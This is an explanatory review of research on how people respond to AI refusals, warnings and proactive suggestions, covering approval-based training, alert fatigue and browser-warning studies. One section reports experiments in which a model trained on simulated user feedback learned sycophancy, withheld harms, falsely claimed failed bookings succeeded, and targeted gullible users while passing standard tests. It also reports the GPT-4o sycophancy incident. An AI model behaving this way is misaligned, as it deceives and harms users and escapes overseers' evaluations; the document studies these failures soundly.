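Wording affects how people feel about a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of answering potentially harmful requests on 480 people. Participants liked full compliance best, even when the researchers had given them a malicious purpose. They liked "partial compliance" next best, and it more than halved negative perceptions compared with a flat refusal.

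In a partially compliant reply, the assistant is deliberately vague and doesn't say that it has left anything out. That may be a good way to handle someone who wants dangerous instructions, but if an assistant gave a safety warning the same way, the person might never learn that there was a problem.

These studies measured how people felt about refusals, and didn't test whether better wording made them comply. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments comes closer, because it varied whether the AI's verdict on a dispute sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to participants' willingness to make amends, but an endorsing verdict reduced it by 28% compared with a disapproving one.

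### What happened when companies trained on approval

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

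The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The case doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

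Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update. The company has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

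In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the alternatives throughout the three weeks.

Meta ran a more controlled test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart from the user, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested them on real users.

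| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Because follow-up questions are interventions, training on approval made this system intervene less, though the figure doesn't show how many of the missing questions would have been useful.

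The heart predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people tend not to react positively to a refusal. Filtering the training data helped only a little, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety scores fell in both versions anyway. Han and colleagues still consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, because it lost little helpfulness and didn't say goodbye repeatedly.

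Rewards based on human preferences don't always make such problems worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. The model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and they used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the model neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

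### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far the problem can go by using AI models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' ratings. It learned all three faults:

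- **Flattery:** In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Silence:** When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, the model learned to leave out the negative consequences.
- **Persuasion:** When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which users couldn't check, or to talk them out of the trip.

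The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage people from travelling, which was harder to detect than lying. For example, it mentioned bad weather in New York.

In another test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while treating the other 98% properly. A further check showed that this didn't depend on the descriptions implying gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A reviewer might also miss the problem, because 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of including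 none with a susceptible user.

The researchers designed the simulated users to give this kind of feedback, and Williams and colleagues call the harmful-advice scenario unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit susceptible users when their feedback rewards this, but not how often real feedback does. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, though all the models tested are now more than two years old.

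### Replies to the argument

The most practical reply is that people switch off systems they dislike, and an unused system can't help anyone. Trębacz and colleagues gave this reason for limiting false alarms in OpenAI's code reviewer. Nahar and colleagues found that even rare refusals with explanations slightly lowered average satisfaction. Han and colleagues reported that new users at Meta who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, although this is only a correlation.

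But continued use doesn't prove that a system is helping. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that endorsed them, so a company that rewarded its chatbot for return visits instead of ratings could get the same flattery.

Defenders of acceptance can also argue that people often know their own interests better than a designer does. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students an AI planning coach that contacted them every morning and evening for two weeks. The students adopted its useful suggestions, corrected its assumptions, and sometimes resisted or stopped engaging. The coach could be rigid and promise more than it could do, so a developer who attributed all their resistance to a dislike of good advice would have missed real faults. Even a preference for agreement can be reasonable, since someone who wants comfort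 after a bad day and gets it hasn't been misled.

This reply is weaker when people can't see what they are approving. A traveller who doesn't know a booking failed can't rate it properly. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the sycophantic AI as objective or honest, so they seem to have believed they were getting an independent opinion.

One compromise is to monitor acceptance without rewarding it. Meta's heart predictor could do this, because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the hearts that ten other versions of the chatbot received from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using it to help decide whether to release a new version, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

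But a release rule can bring the incentive back. If a company blocks every version that receives fewer hearts, it may block one that has started to correct people more often. If it builds ten versions and releases the most popular, it selects for approval even if it trained none of them for it. A fall in acceptance is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a reason to block a release. Google's engineers investigated when developers complained about a check that was always right.

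### The freedom to override

A separate argument against rewarding acceptance is that people's freedom to make their own decisions has value in itself, even when they decide badly. This argument would apply even to a system that was always right. Suppose an assistant correctly warns a man that the bookshop he wants to open will lose money, and he understands the forecast but opens the shop anyway. On this view, an assistant that kept pressing him until he gave up the idea would have wronged him, even if he ended up richer.

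Sharma and colleagues describe people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. An AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's therefore risks disempowering that user, even if its designers mean well.

By this standard, flattery, silence and persuasion can all make the man less free, even if he can dismiss any message with one click. Flattery or silence could leave him with a false idea of the shop's prospects, and persuasion could lead him to pursue a goal that isn't his. The argument isn't a reason for designers to hold back unwelcome facts, because the man needs a clear forecast to make the decision his own.

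The argument also gives designers a reason to make overriding easy. They could raise acceptance of correct interventions by hiding the dismiss button or repeating a warning until the person gives in. These tactics wouldn't lower the design's scores for precision, recall or conditional acceptance.

Autonomy is a weaker defence of an override when other people bear the consequences. A doctor who ignores a correct allergy warning puts a patient at risk, and a programmer who ships a known security flaw exposes the software's users. In a hospital, the patient's autonomy matters most, and it can justify an override, as when a dying patient prefers comfort to safety. Sharma and colleagues also hold that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

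People may also choose to let an AI decide, as when someone asks an assistant to pick a restaurant. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a problem in itself. But acceptance alone doesn't show whether a choice reflects what the person wanted. Some users in their data sent people close to them messages the assistant had written, which would count as successes in an acceptance log, then regretted it and told the assistant "it wasn't me".

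## Whether people ignore warnings because they are wrong or because there are too many

Some people override a warning after thinking about it, like the man who opened his bookshop despite the forecast. Many others dismiss warnings after barely looking at them, and researchers disagree about why. If people do this because earlier warnings were wrong, they should start heeding warnings again once they become more accurate. But if they have seen the same message too often or are too busy, they would ignore even a far more accurate system.

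There are three main explanations for why people ignore warnings. Learned distrust means people have found earlier warnings wrong and expect the next one to be wrong too. Habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, and it should happen even if every warning is right. Overload means people face too many demands at once to consider each warning properly. These explanations predict different responses to the same change.

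| Change | Learned distrust | Habituation | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of warnings, more of them correct | Acceptance rises | Little change | Little change |
| Fewer warnings, same share correct | Little change | Acceptance rises | Acceptance rises |
| Same warnings with a new appearance | Little change | Acceptance rises | Little change |
| Same warnings, more other work | Little change | Little change | Acceptance falls |

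It is hard to make only one of these changes in practice. Suppose a hospital shows 100 alerts a day, of which 10 are correct, and then removes 50 incorrect ones. Doctors now see half as many alerts, and precision has doubled to 20%. If acceptance rises, any of the three explanations could account for it. To separate accuracy from number, researchers would have to show some doctors 100 alerts with 20 correct, and others 50 alerts with 5 correct.

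### False alarms and learned distrust

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect, or false alarm effect, in a 1984 book. Weinberger and Felt's *A Week to Remember* quotes his claim that "each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system". Breznitz expected this loss of credibility to spread to similar warnings, and *A Week to Remember* gives an example from a simulated email scam. One participant said the warning that would have protected them looked like ones they had learned to ignore at work.

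In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, participants worked on a task while hearing alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and wants to be right as often as possible. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the real emergencies.

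Matching also limits the benefit of better accuracy. At the second imaginary hospital described earlier, 10% of alerts were correct, and clinicians accepted 10% of both the correct and the incorrect ones. If precision doubled to 20% and clinicians continued to match it, they would still ignore 80% of the correct alerts. Precision would have to reach about 90% before they accepted 90% of the correct alerts.

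However, people may still be judging each alert on its merits when their acceptance rate is close to the precision. In the Seoul emergency department, about 7% of alerts were correct and physicians accepted about 7%, but they accepted correct alerts far more often than incorrect ones.

Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. The studies of AI advice described earlier use "reliance" more broadly. In principle, false alarms weaken compliance and missed dangers weaken reliance. A doctor who dismisses every drug-interaction alert may still assume that a prescription without an alert is safe, but an override rate would measure only the dismissals.

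A hospital that shows only its most certain alerts may therefore improve compliance while making the absence of an alert less trustworthy, as with OpenAI's code reviewer. Later experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley suggest that trust in alerts and trust in their absence are not fully independent, because frequent false alarms weakened both.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that people generally do worse with an automated aid than without it when its reliability is below about 70%. Reliability in such experiments usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it gives no warning, so the threshold can't be applied directly to hospital alerts with a precision under 10%.

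Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and an alert system flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 safe ones. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 prescriptions, so its reliability is 90%. But only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct, a precision of 8.3%. Designers therefore can't use the 70% threshold as a target for precision. The threshold is also based on how well people performed, not on how many alerts they accepted.

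### Responses that weaken with repetition

Brain imaging provides some of the most direct evidence of habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people repeated security warnings in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to Weinberger and Felt's summary, visual processing decreased after one exposure and had fallen substantially after thirteen. Learned distrust can't easily explain the early decrease, because one viewing gave people little chance to find out whether the warnings were accurate.

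A familiar message takes less effort to recognise, so lower brain activity doesn't necessarily mean that people will ignore a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore combined a brain-imaging experiment with a field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They compared ordinary warnings with "polymorphic" ones, which change appearance each time. Over a five-day working week, attention declined but partly recovered between days. It declined less for the polymorphic warnings.

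In the field experiment, people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded fewer warnings as time went on, but the decline was much smaller for people who saw polymorphic warnings, whose appearance changed. These changes did not make the warnings more accurate or less frequent, so the comparison is good evidence that habituation affects what people do as well as how their brains respond.

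### Repeated reminders and workload in clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested for overload and habituation using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

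The number of patients clinicians saw or appointments they had in a year made no clear difference to how often they accepted reminders. But their acceptance rate fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit.

That fall could happen without clinicians becoming careless, if they have time to deal with only a limited number of reminders per visit. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. At an acceptance rate of 20%, that clinician accepts 0.64 of them. With 4.2 reminders and a rate 30% lower (14%), the clinician accepts 0.59, which is nearly the same. If limited time is the explanation, adding a reminder mostly changes which ones clinicians act on.

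Alert overload doesn't explain all the results. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured cause, such as these clinicians having more patients who take many medicines.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could check the accuracy of more than a million messages. They therefore can't show whether clinicians were tired of the repetition or were sensibly ignoring messages that contained nothing new.

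Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it. The higher rate could reflect habit, or it could reflect consistent judgement, since a patient who refuses a vaccine in March may well refuse it again in May.

If habituation were important, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder at first and then less and less. Only one of the six new reminders in the study followed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, though, and clinicians who already received more than 4,000 reminders a year may have stopped noticing the format before the new ones arrived.

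Other studies that Ancker and colleagues summarise have mixed results. In one, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced the odds that people remembered the content by 41%. That trial is stronger evidence about the effect of message volume because the researchers controlled how many messages people received, but it measured memory rather than action. A large review of hospital alerts found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

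### Painkiller alerts and what doctors already know

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Sanford Health, an American hospital group, showed clinicians 2,361 of these alerts about 978 patients between May 2020 and December 2024. Clinicians accepted 62.6% of them by lowering the dose, choosing another drug or cancelling the painkiller.

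Massmann and colleagues found slightly more alerts on average in overridden cases than in accepted ones (2.23 versus 2.01), but the number of alerts was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for other factors. In their discussion, they still say that each additional alert made an override more likely. The strongest of the other factors was whether the patient had received such a painkiller before. If so, the odds of an override were 39 times as high.

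Clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts about patients with no earlier prescription for these painkillers. They accepted 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% when it was more recent. The researchers chose the 409-day cut-off after looking at the data, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the overall difference is very large.

The alert was equally accurate about patients' genes in all three groups, but it was less useful for patients who had apparently taken the drug without trouble. Clinicians may therefore ignore an accurate warning because it adds little to what they know, which is a different problem from false alarms, repetition or lack of time. A hospital could fix this problem by having the system check earlier prescriptions before it shows the alert. But nobody followed the patients to see whether they tolerated the drug, and the genetic risk comes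 partly from long use at high doses.

The study can't rule out habituation, because it counted alerts per patient, not per clinician. The yearly override rates, which are only a rough check, didn't rise steadily as the alerts became familiar. Clinicians overrode 40% of the alerts in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024.

When doctors describe why they ignore alerts, they mix the explanations. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described reading an alert the first time, then dismissing it on later days because it wasn't relevant, without remembering which drugs it mentioned. Others found alerts tiring to interpret. Some paid more attention after making a mistake, but one said the old habit returned once nothing had gone wrong for a while. That relapse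 fits both habituation and learned distrust, because a doctor who repeatedly dismisses alerts without incident also learns that dismissing them is safe.

### Why people heed some browser warnings and ignore others

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million malware, phishing and certificate warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. This can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the site incorrectly.

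The researchers measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed to reach the site. This is an override rate, and anyone who closed the page counted as having heeded the warning.

| Type of warning | Accuracy | Click-through, Firefox | Click-through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Nearly always correct | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Nearly always correct | 9.1% | 18.0% |
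| Certificate | Often a false alarm | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People bypassed the types of warning that were often wrong far more than the types that were nearly always right, most of which they heeded. This is what we would expect if people learn from false alarms to distrust a type of warning.

The number of warnings seems a less likely explanation for that gap. Over about a month, Chrome users who saw any malware warnings saw 2.8 on average, while those who saw any certificate warnings saw 3.7, a small difference compared with the 47-point difference in click-through. But the averages may hide a minority who saw far more certificate warnings, and they don't include earlier months. The warnings also differed in wording, design and the danger they described, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

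Chrome's most common certificate warning also had the highest click-through rate. Warnings about an untrusted issuer (the organisation that vouches for the site) made up 56% of the total, and people bypassed 81.8% of them. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people bypassed 57.4%. People took 1.7 seconds or less to click through about half of the issuer warnings they bypassed, compared with 2.7 seconds or less for expired certificates.

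Akhawe and Felt interpret the faster clicks as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also suggest that people may click faster when they expect the warning. An untrusted issuer triggers a warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work. Because these are observations of ordinary browsing, they can't separate the effect of seeing a warning often from the effect of having good reason to think it is false.

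Much of the gap between the two browsers may come from how they handled repeat visits rather than from how much attention people paid. After someone bypassed a certificate warning, Firefox by default remembered the decision permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again. Suppose a woman leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warnings. In Chrome she sees ten warnings and bypasses nine, a click-through rate of 90%. In Firefox, the same visits produce two warnings, and she bypasses one, a rate of 50%.

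Chrome also prevented people from bypassing certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the figures don't include those warnings. If Chrome users would have heeded all of them anyway, their omission could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

### What browser redesigns achieved

To get more Chrome users to heed certificate warnings, Google's researchers put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome, which raised adherence (the acceptance rate) to 44%. They estimated that the warning's design explained between a third and a half of the difference in adherence between the browsers.

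*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reported a test of a new warning design with simpler text, a bright blue button for leaving the site and an "Advanced" link that people had to click before they could continue. Each version of the warning appeared more than 4,000 times to randomly assigned users of test versions of Chrome.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
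| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

After Google released the grey version to all users, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. The redesign didn't make the warnings more accurate or less frequent, so people must have been bypassing many of them for other reasons. The lasting effect suggests that novelty wasn't the main cause of the rise. But most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so the design's effect might wear off much faster for a doctor who sees dozens of alerts a day.

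Higher adherence didn't necessarily mean better judgement. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so some of the increase probably came from people avoiding safe sites. People also didn't understand the threat much better. In a survey, they chose between two possible consequences of ignoring the warning, and 49.2% chose correctly with the new text and 37.7% with the old, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

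Weinberger and Felt varied how often warnings reappeared instead of how they looked. They randomly assigned Chrome users to versions that differed in how long they remembered a decision to bypass a warning, from one browsing session to three months. Over 28 days, these users saw about 1.6 million warnings. The researchers also calculated a "regret rate", the share of repeated warnings that people heeded after earlier bypassing the same warning.

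| How long Chrome remembered the decision | Adherence | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Removing warnings that people would mostly have bypassed raises the adherence rate even if nobody's behaviour changes, so the increase in adherence may not mean that people pay more attention when they see fewer repeats. Of every 1,000 warnings in the first group, people heeded about 564. Suppose that a longer memory removes 320 repeats, of which people would have heeded 51 (16%, the group's regret rate). They then heed 513 of the remaining 680 warnings, or 75%, without paying any more attention.

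Some of the improvement may still be real, but these rates can't show how much. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of accuracy. A warning that someone has already bypassed is probably more likely than average to be a false alarm, so removing repeats should also raise the precision of the remaining warnings.

Remembering decisions for longer also carries a risk, because a person who wrongly bypasses a warning during a real attack is not warned again until the decision expires. Google chose one week as a compromise and released it in September 2015. Adherence among users generally was then 71.8%, and the regret rate was 18.2%.

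More recent changes to Chrome are also meant to keep warnings rare or show how certain the danger is. Google (2024) described new download warnings that distinguish suspicious files from dangerous ones. It reported that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly, but gave no figures.

In October 2026, Google began warning all Chrome users by default before they open a public site over an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) had explained in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome wouldn't repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three.

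These warnings are always right that the connection is insecure, but most such connections probably never come under attack. If people start to bypass more of the warnings over the next few years, even though they remain rare, that would suggest that people can lose trust in warnings that no harm follows, even when they see few of them. Thompson and colleagues published how many warnings people saw in the trial, but not how many they heeded.

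### Whether better accuracy alone would restore acceptance

Researchers can answer this only if they vary accuracy while holding the number of warnings constant. None of the field studies did so.

| Study | Accuracy | Number or repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss and colleagues | Varied by the researchers | Not the variable under test |
| Vance and colleagues | Not varied | Repeated exposure, with varied appearance |
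| Ancker and colleagues | Not measured | Differed between clinicians |
| Massmann and colleagues | Not measured | Differed between patients |
| Akhawe and Felt | Differed between types of warning | Differed between types and browsers |
| Weinberger and Felt | Probably rose as repeats were removed | Varied by random assignment |
| Felt and colleagues | Not varied | Not varied |

Bliss's experiment and the browser data make it likely that better accuracy would raise acceptance, at least for warnings that people have learned to distrust, but accuracy alone probably wouldn't be enough. People in the phone-app experiment heeded fewer warnings over time, and changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. Chrome's redesign nearly doubled adherence in the test without changing the warnings' accuracy. The useful way to improve the painkiller alerts would be to account for what the clinician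 already knows, which an audit of whether the genetic warning was correct might overlook.

Hospitals can also mistake the removal of bad alerts for a recovery of trust. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts about drug interactions. At a 93% override rate, pharmacists accept 70 of every 1,000 alerts. Suppose the hospital removed 500 alerts that pharmacists would have overridden. Pharmacists would still accept 70 of the remaining 500, so the override rate would fall to 86% without any change in their behaviour.

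To find out whether the pharmacists had become more attentive, the hospital would need to compare how often they accepted correct alerts before and after the change, counting only the kinds of alert it kept. It could then remove incorrect alerts on some randomly chosen wards and, on other wards, remove the same number of alerts, with correct and incorrect ones in their usual proportions. Both groups would see the same number of alerts, so a difference in how often they accepted the correct ones would show the effect of accuracy. The second group would lose some correct alerts, so the hospital should limit the test to alerts about minor risks.

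## How timing and presentation change acceptance when accuracy does not

The Chrome redesign changed how a warning looked, but designers can also change when a message appears. If timing matters as much as appearance, an acceptance rate partly measures what people were doing when they saw the message. Facebook's move from nightly bug lists to comments during code review suggests that timing matters, but the two deployments reported different bugs. A better test would show people the same message at different moments.

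### Interruptions during and between tasks

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, ran such a test with 50 people. Participants worked through tasks that took about half a minute each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Now and then a window covered their work, and they had to pick a title for a news story or decide what to do with imaginary shares. Half the participants saw the window about halfway through a task, and the other half just after finishing one. The tasks and interruptions were otherwise the same.

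| | Between tasks | Mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10 tasks | About 1 | About 2 |
| Annoyance at the interruption (scale of 1 to 25) | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 6.3 | 11.7 |

Within the mid-task group, interrupted tasks also took 3% to 27% longer than uninterrupted ones, depending on the kind of task. Completion times didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although the abstract presents the 3% to 27% range as a comparison between them.

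People in the mid-task group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were keeping some attention free for the next interruption. If so, a badly timed intervention policy diverts attention from the task even when nothing is on the screen. The cost-benefit formulas described earlier leave this out because they count attention only for interventions that people see.

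The experiment didn't measure acceptance, since participants had to respond to every window immediately. The same is true of a smaller experiment in Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* (2004), which compared moments within a task. The researchers first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer work and mark where one step ended and the next began, then used the answers to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. In a document-editing task, for example, a good moment was just after someone corrected a spelling mistake, and a bad one was while they were typing the correction.

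Sixteen people then did editing, searching and video-summary tasks while news pop-ups appeared. They reported 56% less annoyance at the predicted good moments than at the bad ones, and 43% less than at random moments. The comparison with random moments is more relevant to most software, which can't detect what its user is doing. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) found that people were less annoyed and resumed their work faster when interruptions came at task boundaries with low mental workload rather than high.

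The interruptions in the first two experiments were unrelated to participants' work, and delaying them by a few seconds did no harm. But a warning about a dangerous dose may be useless once the doctor has signed the prescription. By Horvitz's reasoning, a designer should hold a message until the next boundary only if the reduction in disruption outweighs the harm of the delay.

### Offers of help after a commit or a rejected edit

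Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested the idea of boundaries on professional programmers. They added a proactive assistant to Fleet, a code editor from the software company JetBrains. It offered suggestions for improving code quality after three kinds of event:

- **Ambiguous request:** The developer asked the editor's AI to change some code, and a language model judged the request unclear.
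- **Declined edit:** The developer rejected a change that the AI had proposed.
- **Commit:** The developer recorded a finished set of changes in the project's history.

The researchers logged 229 offers on 18 machines over five days of use, and 15 developers completed the surveys. Developers could engage with an offer (open the suggestions in a chat panel), dismiss it or ignore it.

| Event | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed or ignored |
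|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 54% |
| Declined edit | 39 | 31% | 69% |
| Commit | 155 | 52% | 48% |

After declined edits, developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers and ignored only about 8%. After ambiguous requests, they dismissed 23% and ignored 31%.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers are most receptive at natural boundaries in their work, but the table only partly supports this. Ambiguous requests also come in the middle of a task, yet developers engaged with offers made at that point almost as often as with offers after a commit. Engagement was low only after declined edits, when the developer had just turned down the AI's work and may not have wanted more of it at any time. One participant said the offers felt "like advertisement".

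The offers also differed in content and appearance. After a commit, a pop-up in the corner of the editor offered a review of the finished changes. After a declined edit, a small cue near the cursor offered further suggestions, such as another way to make the change or the reasoning behind the rejected one. A developer might want a review but not an explanation, regardless of when each is offered.

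Engaging with an offer also differs from accepting a suggestion. Developers decided whether to open the chat before they saw what was in it, so the engagement rate can't reflect whether a particular suggestion was right. In the survey, only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them, although 66% said the feature helped them finish tasks faster. One developer complained that the assistant had summarised their changes and presented the summary as suggestions. Some developers may have opened the chat for a second look at their code, without expecting much from it.

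Dismissals are ambiguous too. Before the field study, the researchers watched seven JetBrains developers use an early version and concluded that developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of the suggestions.

Engagement stayed stable over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the offers remained useful after repeated exposure. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, and the people who liked the feature least may have left. Suppose ten keen developers each open 70% of their offers on the first day and eight others each open 25%, for an average of 50%. If only eight of the keen developers are still active on the fifth day and each now opens 50%, the average is unchanged even though each opens a smaller share of their offers than before.

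The study also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to suggestions in the chat when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret the shorter time as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand.

The difference in times has other possible explanations. The times cover only suggestions that developers accepted or copied, 33 from proactive conversations and 50 from requested ones. The proactive suggestions were mostly patches ready to apply, and only 15% were example snippets that developers had to adapt themselves, compared with 42% of the requested ones. Developers may also have asked for help with harder problems. The statistical test is doubtful too, because it is meant for matched pairs but the researchers used it on 33 suggestions drawn at random from each group.

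A quick response isn't necessarily a good one. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, people dealt with interruptions about 15% faster during a task than between tasks, perhaps because they wanted to get back to work. The difference was not quite statistically significant. A developer who accepts a patch in 45 seconds may have understood it easily or checked it less carefully.

### The same AI model with more frequent suggestions

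In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment that kept the AI model constant and changed how the assistant behaved. Each of 65 students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version waited 20 seconds between sets of suggestions and showed three at a time. The preview version also let students see how a suggestion would look in their code. The persistent version had no preview, waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time.

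| Version | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat | Increase in test cases passed over ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 18.0% |
| Preview | 80% | 12.1% |
| Persistent | 47% | 11.6% |

Students who disliked the persistent version called it distracting and annoying, yet it raised test scores by about as much as the preview version. The proactive versions could read the students' code and the ordinary chat could not, so the scores don't show that interrupting people helped. Students might have done as well with a chat assistant that read their code and waited for questions.

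In this experiment, the version with higher acceptance also depends on whether acceptance means opening a suggestion or copying it. Students opened more suggestions per task with the persistent version than with the standard one (9.5 versus 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 versus 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant.

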